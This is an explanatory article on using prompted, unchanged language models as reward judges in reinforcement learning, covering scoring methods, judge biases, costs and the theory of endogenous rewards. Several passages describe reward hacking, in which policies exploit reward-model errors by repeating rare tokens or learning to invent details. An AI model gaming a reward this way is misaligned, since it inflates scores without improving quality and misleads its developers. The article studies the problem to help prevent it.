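# Using an Unchanged Language Model as a Reward Judge Through Prompting

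## Trained reward models and prompted judges

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

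Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An instruct model replies that the capital is Paris. Developers make instruct models by training a pretrained model further on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on data about which responses people prefer. Instruct models generally also accept a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that sets a role or a list of rules.

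### Why every response needs a score

Reinforcement learning usually comes after these stages. The model being trained, now called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, and something outside the policy returns a number, the reward, that measures how good the response was. The training algorithm works out which change to the weights would make that response more probable, then multiplies the change by a figure derived from the reward, so that good responses become more likely and bad ones less likely. The algorithm cannot update the weights without a reward, and scores stored from an earlier run do not help much because the policy keeps changing and producing new responses.

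For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward, such as by checking the final answer to a math problem against the known solution. No such program exists for judging whether an email is tactful. People could score the responses, but training produces too many for this to be practical. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, already used 31,000 prompts. Developers therefore need an automatic scorer for these tasks.

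### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The usual scorer is a reward model trained on pairs of responses. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date. Response B advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A human labeller marks A as better. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

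Next, the developers take a language model, often the instruct model they already have, and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, r. They fit this number to the labellers' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

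The formula follows from a simple model of choice. Each response has a fixed worth r, and the labeller perceives that worth plus some random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing A is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in worth between A and the other response. This model therefore treats disagreement between people as noise around a single shared scale, even when they want different things.

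Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose A about 82 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, this loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, it would be 1.70, and training would push r(A) up and r(B) down much harder. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. A score of 2.0 therefore means little without the score of another response to the same prompt.

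With the scorer in place, the developers train the policy to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It averages, over responses the policy writes, the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that maximises this objective. It multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If A and B, with the two scores above, are the only possible responses and the starting model gives them equal probability, the best policy writes A 82% of the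 time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it almost never writes B.

That is fine if A is better, but if the gap of 1.5 was a mistake, a low β makes the policy produce A almost every time because of a moderate scoring error. The danger is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but quality does not. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Anthropic researchers who split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so the later gains came from peculiarities of one model. The penalty slows this process but does not correct the reward model's errors.

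### Judging by instruction

With a prompted judge, developers write a prompt instead of collecting data and fitting a reward model. They take an existing language model, describe a good response in its system prompt, and show it the responses to evaluate. The judge's weights don't change. A widely copied prompt, written in 2023 for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the judge to compare two responses impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is also told to ignore the length and order of the responses, explain itself briefly, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Other methods use a number from the judge's token probabilities instead of a written verdict. The policy training that follows can stay the same, including the drift penalty.

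The terms in this field overlap badly. *RightDiff* (2026) separates off-the-shelf models that judge from a prompt alone, scalar reward models of the kind described above, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement but are trained to judge. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms. *RightDiff*'s distinction is more useful here because good results from a specially trained judge are weak evidence about a judge without that training.

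In 2017, researchers trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play, and by 2019 others had applied the method to language models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model choose between responses based on written principles, then trained a reward model on those choices. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) skipped the separate reward model. They put the user's objective in a prompt and used GPT-3 directly as the reward function for agents in simple games and negotiations. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (June 2025) argued that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a usable reward, which they called endogenous.

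### Data, cost, criteria and errors

The clearest advantage of a prompted judge is that it needs less human-labelled data. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert also mentions budgets of $100,000 to $1 million for human data. In a small direct comparison by Kwon and colleagues, an agent had to accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money according to a user's taste, for example by rejecting anything under 30%. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and a small supervised model labelled new splits about equally well. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate but the supervised model got worse. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the supervised model could not read the explanation, and without one GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32%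 on average. Anyone using a prompted judge still needs some labelled comparisons to measure how often it is right.

A prompted judge often needs more compute per score than a trained scalar reward model, which reads the response once and outputs a number. A judge that reasons before its verdict must generate that reasoning token by token for every response in the training run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, collects measurements for generative reward models, which also have to generate text. In one pair of tests they produced roughly 900 to 1,100 tokens per judgement, where the scalar model needed the equivalent of one. Another study found that they took only about five times as long to run, so the ratio depends heavily on how much the judge writes. A prompted judge that only has to give the probability of a single word avoids most of this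 computation.

A small trained model can also cost less to run than a large general one. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 judges that decide whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer, and compared them with a small model trained for that purpose. It reports that the small model costs about one thirtieth as much to run as the leading general models. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns comparisons between websites, likewise notes that a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be both more accurate and cheaper to run. Its prompted judge had to be run twice on every pair, once in each order, because the order affected the verdict. Paying for labels once may therefore be cheaper for a single narrow task that will run for a long time.

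A prompted judge looks most attractive when the criteria need to change. A trained reward model's criteria are fixed in its weights, so a developer who wants shorter answers, or a different balance between caution and helpfulness, has to collect new preference pairs and fit the model again. With a prompted judge, the developer edits a paragraph of the prompt. Kwon and colleagues illustrate this use with one user who wants a stubborn salary negotiator and another who wants a flexible one. Experiments are still needed to determine how faithfully the scores follow the edited prompt.

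Trained reward models and prompted judges make mistakes for different reasons. A trained reward model learns its labellers' inconsistencies and makes further errors on inputs its training data don't cover. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the policy moves further from the preference data as training proceeds, so the reward model must extrapolate, and that small changes of wording can shift its score considerably. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because the reward model happened to learn to score those tokens highly.

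A prompted judge has no preference dataset of its own, so its errors come from its earlier training and from how it interprets its instructions. Recurring errors include favoring its own writing and favoring responses in a certain position. In *OSReward*, the judges' main error was passing attempts that had failed. *ACE-RL* (2025), which proposes a competing reward for long texts, reports that a prompted judge's scores for good and bad responses fell within a narrow range. This hurts training because many algorithms learn from differences between the scores of several responses to the same prompt.

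Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are "high-noise and low-bias", while those from a model are "low-noise and high-bias". This probably applies to rewards too, where the bias should worry a developer more. Random errors push the policy in different directions and partly cancel over thousands of responses, but if a judge always favours confident prose, the policy will learn to write that way. Trained reward models also have consistent faults, such as favouring long answers, so the difference between them and prompted judges is one of degree.

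### Which model does the judging

The common phrase "the model judges itself" can describe very different arrangements. The reward is strictly free of preference data only when the judge is a pretrained model with no further training, but such a model may simply continue the text of the prompt instead of giving a verdict. More often the judge is an instruct model, which follows the request far more reliably. An instruct model has usually been trained on preference data already, so someone else has paid for part of the labelling.

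The judge can also share its weights with the policy, so each training step changes both. Pan and colleagues use the term self-reward for a policy that improves using its own feedback. A fixed judge keeps the same weights throughout the run, even if it began as a copy of the policy.

These cases are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues, for example, use "base model" for both pretrained models and models with supervised fine-tuning. Their accuracy tests use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruct model from Alibaba. In their reinforcement learning run, the policy and the judge both start as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, but only the policy's weights change, so a fixed copy of the policy's starting model judges its outputs. A result from one of these set-ups may not hold for the others.

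In the broad sense, an "endogenous reward" is any reward read out of a language model without changing its weights. A verdict reward comes from the model's answer to a question about the response. For the student's email, the judge would see the query, response A, and a question asking whether the response meets the criteria, and the reward could be the probability of "Yes". A likelihood reward measures the probability the model assigns to response A itself, given the system prompt and the student's query. Li and colleagues treat the first as a special case of the second, in which the text to be scored is the single word "Yes". In practice, the two can score the same email differently. An excellent but unusually phrased apology might get a high probability of "Yes" even though the model would hardly ever have written it.

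## How a score is read out of a prompted model

A developer can take a score from the words a prompted judge writes or from the token probabilities behind them. The developer can also change the judge's task. These choices can change which of two responses gets the higher reward.

Suppose a developer writes this system prompt: "You help students write to their teachers. A good message is polite, takes responsibility and gives a new date." A student asks, "What should I write to my professor about my late essay?" The policy produces two responses:

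- **Response A:** "I'm sorry my essay is late. I will send it on Friday."
- **Response B:** "My essay is late, and the fault is entirely mine. You will have it by noon on Friday."

All the probabilities given below for these two responses are invented.

### The probability of "Yes"

The simplest way to get a reward from a verdict is to ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability that its next token is "Yes". Li and colleagues print a template for this method. The system prompt contains only the line "You are an AI evaluator" and a description of that role. The user message contains the developer's criteria, the query, and the response. It ends with the question "is the answer a good response?" and an instruction to answer only "YES" or "NO".

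Even so, the judge gives some probability to other openings, such as "The" or "It". Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, remove these by dividing:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Suppose the judge assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20 for response A, and 0.54 and 0.06 for response B. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two gives A a score of 0.75 and B a score of 0.90. Without the division, A would score higher, because more of the judge's probability for B went to words other than "Yes" and "No".

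Garg and colleagues illustrate the method with two Python functions for computing Fibonacci numbers. They are identical except for one added line that returns a wrong value. The correct function scores 0.67 and the faulty one 0.35.

The judge needs to be asked for a verdict. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at what a model predicts immediately after finishing a solution, with no question added. Common tokens such as "Yes" had a probability below e^−9, or about 1 in 8,000, which is too small to be a useful verdict. Their method trains the model to give a meaningful probability at that point, so it isn't judging by prompt alone.

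The main weakness of the Yes/No method is its sensitivity to the wording of the question. Garg and colleagues wrote separate questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When they mismatched questions and tasks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 78% to 58%. If a question is too easy to satisfy, good responses all score close to 1, so the scores barely distinguish between them.

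### A rating averaged over its tokens

A rating scale asks for a degree of quality. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used one in direct RLAIF, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It was an early method for training a language model on a prompted judge's scores without fitting a reward model in between. For summaries, their prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY", and stopped after "SCORE:". They then read the probabilities of the ten possible ratings, rescaled them to sum to one, and averaged:

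s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Finally, they moved the result onto a scale from −1 to 1. A linear conversion is (s − 5.5) / 4.5.

The example might look like this, with no probability on the other ratings:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Top token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.15 |
| Response B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 7 | 7.60 |

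If the judge writes its most probable rating, both responses get a 7. The judge gave B a much higher probability of an 8 or a 9, but the written rating doesn't show this. The averages do, and they become rewards of 0.37 and 0.47.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that some pairs of different rating distributions share a top token but have different averages. The theorem is modest because it covers only the existence of such pairs. Averaging loses information too, since a judge that splits its probability evenly between 5 and 9 produces the same average as one that puts all its probability on 7.

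Tests on labelled pairs show that the lost information is useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the top token with the average across four judges and several kinds of prompt, and the average did better in 92 of 120 cases. When the judge rates responses one at a time, ties explain most of the difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, the top token gave both responses the same rating in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average still picked the labelled better response about 70% of the time. Where the top tokens differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

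A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties when the score is the judge's most likely token. When Wang, Zhang and Choi switched to a scale from 1 to 99, ties fell to 24% with Llama but rose to 20% with GPT-4o. They also tried subtracting a penalty based on the part of the score distribution below its average, so that a response loses points if the judge assigns it a real chance of being bad. This helped slightly in most of their tests.

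Ties matter in training because a common algorithm subtracts the mean reward of all the responses to the same prompt from each reward, then divides by their standard deviation. If there are only two responses and they tie, both values are zero and the model has nothing to learn from. With rewards of 0.37 for A and 0.47 for B, A gets a negative value and B a positive one, and these values would be practically the same if the gap were a tenth as large. Averaging therefore also lets small, possibly meaningless differences affect updates as strongly as large ones.

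Some models split "10" into two tokens, "1" and "0", so on a scale from 1 to 10 the probability of "1" mixes the worst rating with the best. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

### Comparisons and order effects

Instead of rating responses separately, the judge can see both and choose. Lee and colleagues ended this kind of prompt with "Preferred Response=" and read the probabilities of "1" and "2", rescaled to sum to one. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged:

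P(A better) = ½ × [P("1") with A shown first + P("2") with B shown first]

Suppose the judge chooses the first response in both orders. With A first, "1" has a probability of 0.70. With B first, "1" has a probability of 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for A. Across the two orders, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.55, so B wins narrowly. A developer who recorded only the written choices would count one win for each response and call it a tie.

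Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much this matters by having Llama-3.1-8B write a short explanation and then answer "better", "worse" or "equal". On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs that each have a labelled winner, accuracy was 57% when they combined the two written answers and 73% when they combined the probabilities first.

The order in which a judge sees two responses can strongly affect its choice. Lee and colleagues showed three PaLM 2 judges pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest usually chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

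The order in which candidates are presented still affects newer models' verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, estimated almost no order effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong bias towards the second position for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Developers can't infer the size or direction of the effect from a model's maker or release date, so they have to measure it for their own judge and task.

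A developer can cancel a constant preference for one position by running each comparison with the responses in both orders. In the pairwise template from Li and colleagues, the question is "Is 'Response 2' better than 'Response 1'?" and "NO" also covers responses of equal quality. If the developer runs only one order, every tie counts as a win for the response shown first.

Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, which leaves no consistent ranking to turn into rewards. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, Wang, Song and colleagues found contradictions in about 15% of the small sets of responses they examined, most of them involving ties. They reduced this to about 4% by adding the probabilities of win, loss and tie across both orders of the responses and choosing the outcome with the largest total. Ratings and comparisons from the same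 judge also disagreed in 23% of pairs.

For a larger group of responses, the judge can rank the whole list at once. The developer then converts the ranks into rewards, for example by giving 1 to the first response, 0 to the last and evenly spaced values to those between. Ranks don't measure how much the responses differ in quality, and the best of five bad responses still gets a 1.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tried several ways of getting a ranking from GPT-4o. Asking directly for the ordered list was the most accurate, but it was also the most affected by the order in which the responses were presented. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a mild order effect with lists of five responses. A response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the list, when it should have been 20% in every position. Its remedy was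 to shuffle the list for every call. Shuffling does not correct any single ranking, but over many calls it prevents any response from consistently benefiting from its position.

### Checklists and written critiques

A checklist replaces the general question with several narrow ones. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, have a model write yes/no criteria for each query and give each criterion a weight from 1, for polish, to 3, for a core need. The judge then checks the criteria one by one, and the score is the weighted share that the response meets:

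score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

The student's system prompt might yield three criteria: polite (weight 3), takes responsibility (3) and gives a new date (2). If the judge's verdict is that A apologises without accepting blame, A scores 5/8, or 0.63, and B scores 1. The developer can see where A lost points, which would not be clear from a rating of 7 alone.

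The checklist's obvious fault is that it has no criterion to catch an invented date. Both responses promise the essay on Friday, a day the student never mentioned. A policy trained on this checklist could learn to invent dates. Fu and colleagues give a similar case, in which a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A checklist written from a single viewpoint rewarded covering every company and had no criterion for admitting that this was impractical. A response that superficially covered a few famous companies passed. Fu and colleagues therefore have the model write criteria in five roles, such as user, domain expert and educator, and pool the results. This makes gaps less likely but cannot rule them out.

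Some developers put all the criteria into one prompt to make fewer model calls, which reintroduces order effects. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed which response ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least order bias in that test.

A judge can also write a critique before scoring. Lee and colleagues first prompted the judge to explain which summary was better. They then added its explanation to the original prompt and read the probabilities of the verdict tokens as before. Writing the critique first is meant to bring in details that an immediate verdict would miss.

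Besides adding text, a critique makes the verdict depend on the one explanation that the judge happened to write. If the judge writes that B is excellent, nearly all the probability moves to a high rating, even if it was spread across several ratings before. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that on RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.10 without an explanation to 0.04 with one. When they used averaged ratings, skipping the explanation gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

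Lee and colleagues, however, found small gains from rationales when the judge chose between two summaries. This is compatible with the results of Wang, Zhang and Choi, who also found that their smaller judges needed the rationale when they had to pick a winner directly. Sampling several rationales and averaging the verdicts should recover some of the uncertainty lost when the judge writes a rationale first, but agreement with human labels fell when Lee and colleagues tried it. Both groups tested short rationales from models of 2023 and 2024, so their results may not apply to current models that reason at length.

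### The likelihood of the response itself

A likelihood reward needs no verdict. The developer gives the judge the system prompt, the query and the finished response, and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens:

reward = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

Li and colleagues' full formula multiplies this sum by a constant and adds a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt but not across prompts, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Their implementation, EndoRM, also gives later tokens less weight.

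EndoRM differs from the other methods most clearly in its template, which never asks the judge to evaluate anything. The system prompt contains only the preference, and the user's message contains the query and the response under two headings. If the system prompt describes a good message to a teacher, a response that fits the description should become more probable, and the method relies on that increase. Because the template places the response inside the user's message, not where the model would normally write its own answer, the score is not exactly the probability that the judge would have produced that response.

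In the example, response A has 15 tokens and response B has 21, counting punctuation marks separately and "I'm" as two tokens. We assume an average log-probability per token of −1.0 for A and −1.4 for B, because B's wording is less usual. The totals are then −15.0 for A and −29.4 for B, so the likelihood reward favours A, while the Yes/No question, the averaged rating, the comparison and the checklist all favoured B.

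Of the 14.4 gap, 6.0 comes from B's six extra tokens, counted at A's average per token, and the remaining 8.4 comes from B's less usual wording. Length and how usual the wording is have little to do with which message is better. Adding a polite closing line to A would also lower its reward, because every additional token has a probability below one. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the direct effect of length, but A still scores higher, at −1.0 against B's −1.4.

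The two methods also produce scores on different scales. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write A or B, and the drift penalty has β = 1. With the gap of 0.15 between the two "Yes" scores, the best policy would write B about 54% of the time, while with the likelihood gap it would almost always write A. A developer who switches methods therefore has to choose β again.

Length is also a problem for a related reward, which compares the probability of a response under two models, usually one before and one after training. Yang and colleagues point out that the size of this reward grows with length because it is also a sum over tokens, and that wrong solutions to reasoning problems tend to be longer than correct ones. Pan and colleagues mention a method, DICE, that adds a length penalty to compensate.

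Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, avoid summing over the response altogether. They measure how probable various user reactions would be after it, such as "That makes perfect sense!" or "That makes no sense!", and compute:

score = average log P(positive reactions) − average log P(negative reactions)

The method uses ten positive and ten negative prewritten reactions for each of three aspects of helpfulness, then averages the three scores. The reactions stay the same for every response, so a long response no longer loses points just for having more tokens. The score depends instead on how well the model predicts what users would say and on the choice of the sixty reactions.

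### What the methods cost

The number of judge calls varies widely. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one prompt, as is common in current training methods:

| Method | Judge calls for eight responses | Text the judge writes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 8 | One token per call |
| Averaged rating | 8 | One token per call |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | One token per call |
| Ranking of the list | 1 | The ranking |
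| Checklist of 15 to 35 criteria | 120 to 280, plus the calls that write the checklist | One token per call |
| Critique, then averaged rating | 16 | A critique for each response, then one token |
| Likelihood of the response | 8 | None |

The checklist row assumes that each of the five roles used by Fu and colleagues supplies three to seven criteria, with no duplicates. The same checklist can be reused for every response to a prompt. Comparing each response with a single reference response, again in both orders, reduces the number of pairwise calls to 16.

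The number of calls only roughly indicates how long a method takes, since a call that produces a long critique takes far more time than one that produces "Yes". Most of these methods need the judge's token probabilities, but some commercial services return only the written answer. Developers using those services can get only whole-number ratings or written choices.

### Judging with a pretrained model

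A pretrained model continues text and may never give a verdict, so the developer has to write a document whose natural next word is the verdict.

For the late essay, the document could begin with a line describing a good message to a teacher. Four examples follow, each with a student's query, a message, and a last line reading "Good message: Yes" or "Good message: No". The fifth entry contains the query and response A, and stops after "Good message:". Because every earlier entry ended in one of those two words, the model puts most of its probability on them, and the developer can calculate the score the same way as with an instruct model.

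The end of the prompt can further narrow what the model is likely to write next. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) gives a comparison prompt that lists two responses as options (A) and (B) and ends with "The answer is: (". A letter is the most natural continuation after the open bracket, even without worked examples.

Worked examples also show the model what counts as good, so they act as a very small set of preference data. The choice of examples can bias the judge. If three out of four end in "Yes", the model may be more likely to answer "Yes" for the next entry whatever it contains, so a careful developer balances the labels and varies their order. Adding more examples does not always help. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an instruct model comparing summaries agreed with human choices 77% of the time with detailed instructions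 and no examples, and 70% of the time with eight examples.

Pretrained models seem to handle a choice between two words better than a numerical scale. Garg and colleagues used the Yes/No method on both pretrained and instruct models, and the instruct models did consistently better. They compared the method with written ratings from 1 to 5 only on instruct models, because pretrained models did very poorly at giving such ratings. *ALMA* (2024) prompts a pretrained model with a few examples to give a score from 0 to 10, but treats this as a weak baseline and trains its judge further.

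The likelihood reward does not require the model to produce an answer in the right format. A pretrained model only has to assign probabilities to existing text, which is what it was trained to do. However, it may treat the system prompt as the opening lines of a document rather than as an instruction to follow.

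## What the theory proves about a reward inside a language model

A probable response is not obviously a good one, so the likelihood reward needs a justification. Li and colleagues justify it by proving that a model trained on next-token prediction has also solved a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what people want from how they behave. The central algebra is sound, but how far it supports the reward depends on an assumption about who wrote the training text.

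### From next-token prediction to a reward

The derivation treats writing as a sequence of choices. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Each action leads to exactly one new state, s′, the old text with the new token added. Each action earns a reward r(s, a), and a response's total reward is the sum of these rewards over its H tokens.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations by an "expert" and looks for a reward that would explain them. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so Li and colleagues use a version in which the expert also gets a bonus for randomness, weighted by a constant α. This expert doesn't always choose the best token, but chooses better tokens more often:

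P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/α) / (sum of e^(Q(s, a′)/α) over all tokens a′)

Q is called the soft Q-function. It equals the reward for choosing the token now plus the value of the state that follows. The value of a state is:

V(s) = α × log(sum of e^(Q(s, a′)/α) over all tokens a′)

A language model's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities using the first formula above, with α = 1 and the logits in place of Q.

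Fitting Q to the demonstrations means maximising the probability that the formula gives to the expert's tokens. Next-token prediction does the same thing with the training text as the demonstrations, so the logits of a trained model are already a solution to the inverse problem.

The remaining step gets the reward back out of Q. Since Q(s, a) is the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracting that value leaves the reward. This subtraction is the inverse Bellman operator:

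r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α × log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When the rewards for a whole response are added up, the value subtracted for one token is added back for the next. Only the value of the prompt survives, because nothing follows the last token and its value counts as zero:

reward of a response = α × log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

For example, suppose α = 1 and a response has two tokens, each chosen from two options. At the first position, the chosen token has a logit of 2 and the other has a logit of 1. At the second, the logits are 3 and 0. The values of the two states are then 2.31 and 3.05. The reward is 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 for the first token and 3 for the second, for a total of 1.95. The last formula gives the same total, because the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens are −0.31 and −0.05, and 2.31 − 0.31 − 0.05 = 1.95.

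### The guarantees for comparisons and for training

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. Both assume that some true reward exists and that the expert behind the training text is optimal for it in the sense above, which includes the randomness bonus. Both also use ε, the largest difference between the expert's log-probability and the model's across all tokens and contexts.

The theorem on comparisons takes two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between their rewards into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. Using the model's reward instead of the true reward changes this probability by at most:

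α × H × ε / 2

Each response's log-probability is off by at most Hε, so the difference between the two rewards is off by at most 2αHε. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the preference probability is off by at most αHε/2. Li and colleagues bound the error in preferences because the true reward can't be recovered, even from perfect knowledge of the expert.

The theorem on training limits how far two policies can fall short of the expert in average true reward. The original model falls short by at most an amount proportional to H²ε, where H is the length. A policy that maximises the model's own reward falls short by at most 2αHε, which grows in proportion to length. The original model's bound grows with the square of length because a model that imitates an expert can make an early mistake, end up in a context the expert would never have reached, and make more mistakes there.

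Li and colleagues also show that repeating the process gains nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that produced it. Extracting a reward from this policy and training on it produces the same policy.

### What the expert has to be like

The assumption about the expert is easy to satisfy in one sense, because any way of writing is optimal for some reward (α × log P always fits). Even a model trained only on phishing emails contains a reward that scores typical phishing emails highly. The theorems are useful only if the reward that explains the training text is also the one the developer cares about.

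That requires frequency to track quality. With α = 1, a response that the expert writes twice as often as another must be better by log 2, or about 0.69. This is plausible for carefully chosen demonstrations but much less so for web text, where a popular misconception can appear more often than its correction. Li and colleagues warn that a model might reward itself for false or harmful outputs that match its learned patterns, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or a rule-based system.

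In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the derivation and build on the same reward, but object that it measures "statistical likelihood rather than deductive soundness". Their method has the model sample several solutions to a problem and filters them with a check on the outcome. It then adds a correction to the reward based on how far the policy's token probabilities are from a consensus of the remaining solutions. These added steps suggest that they don't trust the log-probability alone to show whether an argument is valid.

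The link to the training text also holds only for models trained on next-token prediction. Many instruct models have had further reinforcement learning or preference training. Their logits still yield a reward, but it explains the model's own outputs and may differ from the reward that explains the training text.

### How much the bounds guarantee

A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound on comparisons is uninformative once αHε/2 reaches 1. For a 500-token response with α = 1, this happens at ε = 0.004. For the bound to be informative, the model's probability for every token in every context, including very rare tokens, would have to be within about 0.4% of the expert's. If the expert gives some token a probability of 0.50 and the model gives it 0.45, ε is at least 0.105, and the bound is uninformative for any response of 19 tokens or more.

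Even a bound below 1 may be too loose to determine which response is better. If the true preference is 60 to 40, the error has to stay below 0.1 to guarantee the right order, which for 500 tokens means an ε below 0.0004. A smaller α doesn't help because, for the same expert, it shrinks the difference between the two true rewards as well as the bound, so both preferences move towards 50 to 50.

These worst-case figures assume that every token's error has the maximum size and that all errors push in the same direction. Real errors partly cancel, so the reward may rank responses well even where the bound guarantees nothing. It ranked better than chance overall on Li and colleagues' labelled comparisons, but that result does not follow from the theorem.

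The bound on training is less fragile. The theorem limits each token's true reward to between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than H. With α = 1, the limit of 2αHε is informative as long as ε is below 0.5. However, the theorem compares only upper limits on the two policies' shortfalls, and a smaller limit doesn't prove a smaller shortfall. If the original model could be up to 1,000 points worse than the expert and the trained policy up to 50, both might be 10 points worse, or the original might be better. Li and colleagues call this the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models, but they prove only that the trained policy has a smaller upper limit on its shortfall.

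The theorem also leaves out the drift penalty. Without it, the policy that maximises the reward always writes the most probable response to each prompt. Under the assumption about the expert, that is the best response, but for a student asking how to write to a professor, it may be a short stock phrase.

### What training does with a drift penalty

With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), as for any reward. If the judge is a copy of the starting model and sees the same prompt, the reward is α times the log of the starting probability p, plus a constant. The new probability of each response is then proportional to:

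p^(1 + α/β)

Suppose there are three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When α = β, the exponent is 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide by their sum to get the second row of the table. The third row shows a second round, in which the trained policy is both the judge and the starting point.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
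| Starting model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| After one round (exponent 2) | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After two rounds (exponent 4) | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |

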